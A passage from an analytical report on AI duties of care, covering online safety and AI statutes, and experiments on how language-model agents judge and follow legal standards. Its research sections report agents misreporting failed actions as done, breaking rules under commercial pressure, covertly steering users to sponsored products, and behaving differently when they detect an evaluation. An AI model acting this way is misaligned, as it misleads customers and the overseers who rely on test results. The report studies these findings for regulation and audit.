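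The main problem with the standard is that a system can have all four features and still mislead people. When the pension assistant omits the tax, it takes no high-risk step, so it doesn't ask for confirmation. It can give accurate sources for everything it says without flagging any uncertainty about the tax. The log will accurately record the omission. Judging the interface makes negligence easier to decide by turning much of it into a process duty, but the customer would lose a claim that she would probably win under the Canadian tribunal's approach.

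Under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm its system causes however careful it was, so courts would not have to decide whether it took reasonable care. Yao notes that the legal scholar David Vladeck thinks this may be the only stable answer for advanced AI. In the first illustration, the company would pay £20 million for 100 harms without the safeguard, or £9 million for the safeguard and the remaining 20 harms. It would therefore have a financial reason to install the safeguard, and no judge would have to estimate the risk. But it would also pay for harms that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might withdraw a service that helps far more people than it hurts. A company with only £3 million would still have no financial reason to spend £5 million on the safeguard.

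## Duties of care written into online safety and AI statutes

Negligence law usually applies after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Legislatures in Britain, the United States and Australia have tried to make digital companies take care before anyone is harmed, by writing a duty of care into a statute and giving an official the power to enforce it. Most of these duties changed greatly before they took effect, and some never did.

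### Britain splits the duty

In April 2019 the British government proposed a single duty of care that online platforms would owe their users. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible at the time, still thinks this was the right choice. In a hearing published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), he argued that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written.

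By 2021 the draft bill had separate duties instead of one general duty, and so does the Online Safety Act 2023. Among other things, platforms must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, protect children from certain harmful material and handle complaints. One reason for narrowing the duty was to protect free speech. Much lawful speech can harm someone, so a platform with a general duty to prevent harm might delete anything controversial.

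Ofcom writes codes of practice for these duties. The codes are a safe harbour, because a platform that takes the recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding duty. It may use other methods, but then it has to show that they work. If a platform takes every measure in the children's code and children still see harmful videos because of a feature the code doesn't mention, the platform has met its duty, and Ofcom has to amend the code.

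Ofcom's choice of measures therefore matters a great deal. In October 2025 the House of Lords debated a motion of regret that feedback from victims' groups had not been adequately addressed (Parallel Parliament, *Motion to Regret*, 2025). Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the original duty, told the Lords committee that the codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. She had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions.

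Separate duties haven't ended arguments about what the law means either. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's inquiry into the draft bill, thinks the law requires platforms to look for illegal content before anyone complains. He says Ofcom told the committee that platforms have no such obligation.

### Ofcom's record

In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave a practical reason for relying on codes. He said that until a code exists, Ofcom can't measure what a company has done, and so can't get to enforcement. The first codes became enforceable in March 2025. By that October, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025).

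A year later Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Its online safety director told the Lords committee in a letter that only two of the providers had paid (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Together they had paid £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the early cases involved small overseas companies, some of which had structured themselves to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that is still breaking the law, but not one that has merely failed to pay a fine.

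Ofcom has still penalised far more firms than the FCA has under the Consumer Duty. Much of the difference probably comes from what each regulator has to prove. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom keeps busy with online safety investigations* (2026) describes fines of £1.35 million and £800,000 on two pornography companies that had no age checks. Anyone can confirm such a breach by visiting the site, without having to decide what a prudent company would have done.

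However, easy cases may not change what most children see. *The role and effectiveness of Ofcom* (Booth, 2026) summarises an Ofcom report, published on 22 October, that found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content since the children's duties took effect in July 2025. Wright replied that new harms keep appearing, so an unchanged proportion may hide some progress. That is possible, but the figures can't confirm it without a comparison group of similar children not covered by the Act. They are also poor evidence about the duty Wright proposed in 2019, because Ofcom has been enforcing something narrower.

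### Chatbots in the gaps

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). As a result, when Ofcom investigated the social network X in early 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok app in the same way.

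Parliament has since given ministers the power to close this gap. In December 2026 the government began asking which services to cover, including tools that act on a user's behalf (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects chatbots to need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he already considers too prescriptive. Parliament has also been adding its own rules, including one that gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images (Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026)).

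None of this would help the imaginary bank's pension customer, because the government proposes to extend the duties on illegal content, and an answer that leaves out the tax on a pension is bad but not illegal. Plans for the law began with a general duty to users, but it now leaves out one of the most ordinary ways a chatbot can hurt somebody.

### Colorado removes its duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state AI law in the United States. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The term broadly meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race or sex. Companies that used high-risk AI also had to assess its impact every year and run a risk-management programme. A company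 that carried out the required steps was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the state's attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the Act drew immediate criticism for its scope, its cost to businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations. Attempts to rewrite it failed in 2025, so legislators delayed it until 30 June 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Polis then set up a working group, and that the legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word in May 2026.

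The replacement for Colorado's AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no duty of reasonable care and doesn't require annual impact assessments or risk-management programmes. Instead, companies must tell people when AI is used in important decisions, explain the results and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to American credit-reporting law, which gives consumers the right to information about decisions that affect them.

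An explanation can help someone correct a mistake, but it is a weak way to discover discrimination. Suppose a lender's software approves 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 50 per cent from another with similar finances. The lender tells a rejected applicant that her credit history is too short. That may be true, but it doesn't show her that the software penalises short histories more heavily in her neighbourhood. The impact assessment that Colorado abolished would have been more likely to reveal the pattern, because the lender would have had to examine all applicants' results together.

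Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Goodwin notes that companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. It expects many of them to keep using governance frameworks as evidence of reasonable care, so some of the paperwork designed to satisfy the statutory duty may remain in use even though the duty has gone.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", but legislators changed this to reasonable care, a more familiar test from negligence law, partly to meet objections from AI companies. The bill also required a written safety plan, the ability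 to shut a model down and annual independent audits.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, although a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' questions. His objection concerned which companies the duty of care covered, so it would have applied equally to a bill made up entirely of process duties.

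A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no general duty of reasonable care. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each developer chooses most of what goes into its framework. If a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can compare its conduct with the promise, much as the SEC did with robo-advisers. The state has much less to enforce against a developer that promises very little, although outsiders can see this from the published framework.

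New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops the ban on unreasonable risk and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

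Illinois's new law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The audit requirement revives one of SB 1047's process duties, but not its duty of care. The audits could make published frameworks much more credible, because an auditor can look inside the company. But if auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass every year.

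### Australia moves the other way

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. It requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that it covers AI chatbots as well as games and apps. Under the draft published in September, the new regime would replace the existing industry codes and standards, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). Britain, by contrast, started with a broad duty and ended up with codes.

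The government's reason was the same as Wright's. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) cites an official review that found the existing framework was not keeping up with changes online. In 2024 the responsible minister argued that a duty of care would stop companies from treating safety as something to "set and forget" (Taipei Times, 2024).

The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and to get them it agreed to strengthen the law with changes that included raising the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of US$100 billion, the maximum rises from about US$72 million to US$5 billion. Users can also sue, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Britain's Consumer Duty gives customers no such right. If Australians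 do sue, the courts will gradually explain what reasonable steps are.

*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Act also imposes process duties: platforms must write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. The duty of care may be short-lived, because the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

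### Do process duties replace broad ones?

| Place | Broad duty first proposed | What happened to it | Main requirements now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Care for platforms' users | Split up before enactment | Separate safety duties with codes |
| Colorado | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Repealed before it took effect | Notices, explanations and records |
| California | Reasonable care against critical harm | Vetoed | Published frameworks and incident reports |
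| New York | No release at unreasonable risk | Removed by amendment | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Australia | Reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | Enacted | The duty itself, plus risk assessments |

Four of these five duties disappeared or became narrower. This gives only limited support to the idea that process duties tend to replace broad ones, because New York copied California, which makes them closer to one case than two, and Colorado abolished its main process duties along with its broad one. The American pattern is better described as a move towards disclosure, with companies required to say what they are doing and fewer rules about whether it is enough. Australia is a clear exception, and so is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA added to a large body of existing rules.

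Lobbying explains some of this. AI companies campaigned hard against SB 1047, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's first law, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). Yet Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, although its "reasonable care" standard was no more precise than Colorado's. Companies may object to vagueness mostly when they dislike a law's purpose. Australia's technology lobby welcomed the plan for a duty of care in 2024, before the plan included a fine of 5 per cent of revenue.

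Federal pressure is another possible cause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order criticised Colorado's in particular. Federal pressure can't be the only cause in Colorado, because Governor Polis had doubts about the law from the day he signed it.

A broad duty may also survive more easily where a specialist regulator already exists to interpret it. Britain has the FCA and Ofcom, and Australia has an online safety commissioner, whereas the American bills relied mainly on state attorneys general, who have many other laws to enforce. Five cases are far too few to separate the effect of having such a regulator from differences in politics or constitutional protection for speech.

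The fate of these bills shows what legislators could agree on, but very little about whether the duties would have worked. No company ever had to show reasonable care under Colorado's Act or SB 1047, so there are no compliance records, court decisions or injury figures to examine. Future comparisons between states won't help much with frontier AI either, because a developer normally releases the same model everywhere. If an audit in Illinois makes the model safer, people in Texas benefit too.

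### A harm that nobody listed

Suppose a companion chatbot learns that lonely teenagers stay longer if it makes them feel guilty about logging off. Its developer didn't plan this behaviour or write it into the code.

Under a broad duty, a regulator can act if the developer should have noticed and stopped harmful behaviour by its system. If a code is a complete safe harbour, a developer that follows it is protected until someone amends the code. Under a disclosure law, the developer is liable only if it promised to prevent such behaviour or hid something it had to report. The broad duty covers such harm best, which is why Wright and Woods still defend it.

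The main harm of a broad duty of care is to lawful speech. The US ambassador to Australia warned that vaguely defined harms and enormous penalties would push platforms to censor. His government wanted to protect American companies, but the incentive he described is real. A platform earns almost nothing from one borderline post, so it may delete the post to avoid even a tiny risk of a huge fine. A chatbot developer might likewise make its product refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with a teenager who wants to talk about a friend's death.

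A code reduces this danger because companies know when they have done enough. But if following the code is a complete defence, teenagers bear the risk of any harm the code misses. Colorado's original Act was better in this respect, because following the required steps created only a presumption of reasonable care. Applied to the companion chatbot, that approach would protect a developer that followed the code and had no sign of trouble, but not one whose own logs showed teenagers apologising for going to bed. Colorado repealed the presumption before anyone could learn how often an attorney general would rebut it.

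## Experiments and audits of AI systems

A bank cannot have staff read a million conversations a month, so if it owes its customers a broad duty, it depends on its AI assistant to treat them properly without supervision. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can judge what a standard such as reasonable care requires, and whether they then act on that judgement. Models have become fairly good at judging what a standard requires, but they act on it less reliably.

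### Judging what a standard requires

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test of whether language models, given a situation and what an alleged fiduciary did, could predict an American court's view of the conduct. More than 18,000 court opinions from 2018 to 2022 mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke each opinion into steps, recording the situation, what the alleged fiduciary did and whether the court approved. After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

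Courts approved of about half the actions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score roughly 50 per cent. A small OpenAI model from 2020 scored 27 per cent. It could do worse than chance because models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct. A later OpenAI model scored 73 per cent, and one from November 2022 scored 78 per cent.

The top score is probably too high. One case description says that a bank added "expensive, poor-performing" funds to its staff pension plan, and a model could guess the court's view from that wording without understanding fiduciary duty. The top-scoring model had also written the descriptions, and paralegals were still checking them.

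*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with models in place of people, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When judging negligence, the models, like the original human subjects, gave more weight to what other people normally do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. However, courts don't accept common practice as a complete defence (*The T.J. Hooper*). If a bank asked such a model whether its testing was adequate, the model might approve the testing because other banks tested just as little.

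Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. Each question asked for a number, such as the interest rate for a loan or the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times for each question.

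The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but they varied less and were more favourable to companies and the government. They were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. If a bank relies on a model to decide what is fair, the model may therefore favour the bank slightly more than its customers would. The paper describes these differences as suggestive. The survey questions gave almost no context, the models were told not to reason before answering, and the average person finished the whole survey in under seven minutes. A model given a full transcript might judge quite differently.

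Uniform answers can also hide a real disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing how land looks or simply maintaining it, but the paper warns that people who ask a model such questions tend to assume there is one correct answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret ordinary words in legal texts and found that rephrasing a question could change the answer. The models were wrong about a fifth of the time. Two customers with the same problem could therefore get different treatment if they described it differently.

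### Acting on the standard

A model may correctly describe what the law requires and still not comply. Researchers in the new field of legal alignment work on this problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines the field as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave agents realistic commercial jobs in which they could choose copyrighted material. Agents often prioritised finishing the job over obeying the law, and those that were better at the job were not reliably more law-abiding. Their behaviour depended heavily on the user's instructions. Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose far more copyrighted material when users told them to disregard legal constraints. Agents built on proprietary models were less affected by such instructions.

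The study also tested people, which few others do. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, people chose protected works about as often as the proprietary models did. When the instructions said to respect copyright, both people and models improved greatly, but people did better than every model. An agent can therefore follow the law about as often as an employee who has been given no guidance, but improve less than the employee when both are told to follow it.

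Commercial pressure has a similar effect. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as chatbots that help a company's employees buy things. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of what colleagues had got away with each led to large failures to follow the rules. Stating the penalty for a breach could make compliance worse, because a model might weigh the penalty against the benefit and decide to break the rule. Black had worried that uncertain duties would lead firms to make this calculation, but here the chatbot made it without anyone at the firm deciding to break the rule.

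Writing the rule into a chatbot's standing instructions was not enough to make it comply. Neither the models' scores on standard tests nor their developers' descriptions of the training predicted which models would. To meet its duty, the bank therefore has to test the model in its own setting, with customers who pressure the model and sales targets that conflict with customers' interests. Picking a highly rated model and telling it to treat customers fairly is not enough.

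*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break European law when given innocent requests. It covers only single steps, but a pension transfer takes many. An agent could break the law through a series of steps that each look harmless.

### Proxies and fairness

One objection to governing AI through broad duties is that AI systems only optimise proxy measures and cannot reason about fairness, so an assistant could not follow an instruction to treat customers fairly.

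The part about proxies has a sound basis, as the boat-racing system showed. Nay gives the example of a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks, so its designers change the goal to maximising her chance of a comfortable minimum. It then puts her wealth into assets that would lose most of their value if she tried to sell them. Nay proposes adding the instruction to "serve as a fiduciary to me", so that the model can draw on what it has learned about how fiduciaries behave. But Nay's experiment tested only whether models could predict courts' views, not whether this instruction would change what an adviser did.

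Training a model on a proxy for fairness doesn't show that it cannot judge fairness. A law student who studies only to pass exams may still learn a good deal of law. Arbel, and separately Patel and colleagues, found that models' judgements of reasonableness broadly match those of ordinary people, which is evidence that models can judge fairness. The models may reach these answers by imitating human writing rather than by reasoning as people do, but a customer who gets a fair answer has little reason to care which.

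A weaker version of the objection, that agents can recognise what a duty requires but give it too little priority, is more plausible. In the copyright study, violations fell sharply when users told the agents to comply, so the agents must have been able to recognise much of the protected material they had been choosing. The practical danger is that an assistant able to explain why customers need to hear about the tax will fail to mention it because the bank rewards short conversations.

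### Getting it right every time

Developers usually report how often a system succeeds on a single attempt. A bank also needs to know whether it will succeed every time customers ask for the same thing. Researchers measure this by repeating each task *k* times and counting only the tasks on which every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

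$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

An assistant with a 90 per cent success rate has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43.

In practice the attempts are rarely so alike. Suppose an assistant always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its success rate is also 90 per cent, but it succeeds in all eight attempts on 90 per cent of tasks. This kind of failure is much better for the bank, because staff can find the tenth task and hand it to a human, whereas random failures can affect any task.

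A 2024 test measured how reliably an agent could change orders or arrange refunds when simulated shoppers asked. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on 61 per cent of single attempts but succeeded all eight times on only 25 per cent of tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a harder and more recent version in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance and the internal support desks of an online bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user, who reveals some facts only when asked, and uses software tools to meet the user's needs. A program then checks the company's records, and the agent passes only if it made every required change and no others. Telling the user that a refund has been made, for example, doesn't count if no refund went through. They tested 18 models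 and gave each one 20 attempts at every task.

| Model | Retail | Car insurance | Travel booking | All tasks | Succeeded on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2% | 50.8% | 61.8% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0% | 47.9% | 53.4% | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The first four columns of figures are success rates for single attempts, and the last is the share of tasks on which the model never failed. Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by only nine percentage points on single attempts, but it completed nearly three times as many tasks without a failure. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, Opus 5 would have succeeded on all 20 attempts at fewer than one task in 1,000. It did so on 241 of the 507 tasks, nearly half, and succeeded on only about 36 per cent of attempts at the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once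 on 89 per cent of tasks, so anyone who judged it by one successful demonstration would badly overestimate its reliability.

About 80 per cent of failures, averaged across models, involved trouble with tools. An agent would look something up, get an error and fail to recover, sometimes carrying on as if the step had worked. In another 10 per cent, the agent made the wrong change to the records, which a customer has no way to notice until later. In some of these cases, it told the user that everything was done.

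For a firm under the Consumer Duty, inconsistency is a problem even when average performance is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that grants a refund to one customer and refuses another in the same circumstances. The airline would struggle to justify the refusal. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, because an assistant that left out the tax every time would be consistent but wrong.

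*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms repeat their tests, with more repetitions where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It also proposes that firms set a minimum acceptable result for each measure before testing, and report the measures separately instead of combining them into one score. The FCA had found that many firms could not explain their thresholds. Setting thresholds in advance would at least stop a bank from choosing whichever one its assistant passed, though the bank would still have to decide how low the minimum could be.

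### Advice to different customers

An auditor can test whether an assistant treats people differently because of who they are by asking the same question many times and changing only the description of the person asking. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) does this for financial advice in India, varying the person's gender, caste, education, employment, age, district and whether they live in a town or the countryside. These details substantially changed the figures in the models' projections and how the models framed their advice.

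Some of these changes may be justified. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old should get different advice about the same savings, and a person with an insecure job may need more cash. A different projection for someone of a different caste with the same money and plans is much harder to defend. Auditors therefore must decide in advance which details should matter, and people could reasonably disagree about some, such as district. The Indian results also don't show how a British assistant would treat British customers, but the bank could run the same kind of audit in an afternoon.

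This kind of audit can miss a more ordinary source of unequal treatment, which is that customers ask different questions. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), survey respondents wrote their own requests for advice, and the researchers used the models' answers in a simulation of people's finances up to the age of 60. Simulated people ended up with more wealth when the advice responded to requests from men, people who had used AI before, or people who scored well on a financial knowledge test. The researchers also randomly attached gender and race labels to requests, to separate the effect of what people ask from the effect of how a model treats them.

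A customer who asks "Should I take my 25 per cent tax-free and leave the rest invested?" has given the assistant most of the information it needs, unlike one who asks "Can I have my pension money?" An assistant could answer both questions sensibly, ignore the customers' race and sex, and still leave the second customer worse off. A good human adviser would ask her some questions first. Under the Duty, the bank is expected to notice if some groups fare worse, so it should test its assistant with requests that customers have actually written, not just with clearly worded ones from its compliance department. More wealth isn't always a better outcome, since some people have good reasons to spend their money earlier.

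### Steering customers towards sponsors

The best experimental evidence on commercial steering comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive. Some used an ordinary search engine and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" without telling the participants.

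With the search engine, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20 per cent expected if sponsorship had no effect. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2 per cent chose one. Most didn't notice that it was promoting anything. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to conceal the promotion, fewer than one person in ten detected it.

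This result casts doubt on using disclosure to control conflicts of interest, which is how American robo-advisers mostly meet their duty of loyalty. The label in the experiment appeared at the moment of choice, when it should have worked far better than a paragraph in a brochure.

But the experiment did not show that the steering hurt anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that when the researchers measured whether people would keep their book or take a dollar instead, they found no significant difference between the groups. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. Pension providers don't pay commission at random, and one with high charges can afford to pay more for each customer. Steering people towards whichever provider pays most could therefore do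 much more damage with pensions than with books.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after the operator gently nudged them towards it. The paper repeated the work with twelve models, running each experiment 100 times per model, and obtained similar results. It also found that a request of about thirty tokens, asking for the options in a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

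The defence mainly helps people who suspect they need it, and Salvi and colleagues found that most don't suspect it. The bank could make its assistant show a comparison table by default. If it knew of this simple precaution and didn't take it, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. A table wouldn't stop every kind of steering, because an assistant also chooses which questions to ask, and one that never asks about charges has no reason to mention that the sponsor's are high.

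### Simulated customers and automatic graders

Most of these experiments use invented situations. The simulated users in the business tasks always cooperate and never change their minds, but a recently widowed customer may contradict herself, forget a pension or ask the assistant to decide for her. Success rates with real customers could therefore be lower, though they could also be higher, because researchers tend to choose difficult tasks and real customers can correct an agent that has misunderstood them.

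Many studies also use one model to grade another, because people are too slow and expensive to read tens of thousands of answers. These graders can favour longer answers, answers that come first and answers from their own model. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 messages from their simulated users for statements with no basis in the task. When two people reviewed 120 of these messages, they largely agreed with the models about the messages that had passed, but confirmed far fewer of the supposed errors. A bank that relied on a similar grader would waste time on false alarms. It would have a more serious problem if the grader missed the same errors as the assistant, since two copies of one model may both overlook a tax missing from an answer. The strongest results in this field avoid these problems by checking database records, as Li and colleagues did, or by observing what people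 choose.

Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32 per cent of attempts at the business tasks and the later Opus 5 on 66.5 per cent, and Anthropic has released newer models since. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The test had become too easy to distinguish the best agents by accuracy. Five OpenAI-based agents averaged 93 per cent accuracy in repeated runs, but their stated confidence averaged only 32 per cent. Accuracy scores alone would not reveal this gap, which might lead an assistant to send customers to a human adviser unnecessarily.

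Newer models sometimes perform worse than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65 per cent of attempts at the business tasks, while its later GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58 per cent. The gap was widest in car insurance, where the success rate fell from 63 to 47 per cent. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model for many purposes, but an insurer that switched to it without testing could have given its customers worse service.

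### When a model detects a test

All this evidence assumes that a model behaves in use much as it did in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

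A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does, so the 96 per cent figure alone doesn't show that the test was misleading. Anthropic's figures come closer to showing it. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal workings to look for signs that it recognised a test. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, those signs were linked to a specific choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't reveal whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

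Two small bodies of evidence on that question suggest different answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using a single task for this comparison, and calls it very tentative.

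*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps.

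So a firm can't just assume its assistant will behave worse in use than in testing and add a safety margin. Suppose the bank's tests show the assistant omitting the tax in one of every 1,000 answers about cashing in a pension. With 20,000 such questions a month, the bank would expect 20 misleading answers. If the assistant is five times more careful when it detects a test, roughly the difference peralice found, the true number is 100. If the assistant instead makes more errors in tests than in use, the bank may delay an assistant that would have served its customers well.

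Unlike in the Volkswagen case, nobody has to intend the deception. A model may learn during training to recognise tests, and the bank that buys it may not know. The bank could then honestly give the FCA test results that misrepresent how the assistant treats customers. Expert witnesses face a similar problem if they rerun a customer's question 1,000 times for a court, though less so if they replay the logged conversation exactly.

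Test results are still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, or for finding faults that appear whether or not a model detects the test. But a prudent bank should also measure the same faults in real conversations and report both rates. OpenAI says it has started to track the difference between these rates for its own agents. A bank that does the same still has to work out how many transcripts it must read to draw reliable conclusions about the ones it hasn't read.

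## The statistics of proving good outcomes for individual customers

The bank can learn from transcripts how often its pension assistant gives a bad answer, but not how its customers' retirements would have turned out with a better one. The Consumer Duty requires it to consider both. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* raises a question of cause and effect because it requires firms to be able to identify whether any customers have suffered harm "as a result of" what the firm did or failed to do.

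### The missing comparison

Suppose the 58-year-old who cashed in her pension has £82,000 left when she is 75, and would have had £90,000 if the assistant had mentioned the tax. The bad answer then cost her £8,000. In general, if *Y* is the amount she ends up with,

$$\text{effect of the answer} = Y_{\text{with the answer she got}} - Y_{\text{with a better answer}}$$

The bank must wait 17 years to observe the £82,000, and it will have replaced the model many times by then. Nobody can observe the £90,000, because she will retire only once.

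The British Steel pension scandal shows how much the missing figure matters. In 2017 about 7,700 people took advice and transferred out of the company's pension scheme, giving up a guaranteed retirement income. The FCA estimates that 46 per cent of the advice was unsuitable. Under the FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice*, firms had to pay compensation if their advice was unsuitable and had caused a loss. To measure the loss, they compared the value of a customer's current pension pot with the amount she would now need to buy the income she had given up.

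While the scheme was running, the expected cost of buying a guaranteed income fell. As a result, 70.1 per cent of the scheme's unsuitable cases involved no loss. A consultant quoted in Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m* put the average payment before the scheme at over £60,000. The measured loss depended on the date of the calculation, even though the advice was equally bad in both periods.

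British Steel was also an easy case, because the old scheme's rules specified the pension each member had given up. The bank has nothing similar to compare with, because without the assistant its customer might have paid for advice, asked another chatbot or left her pension alone. Cashing it in might even have left her better off, if the markets fell sharply a month later.

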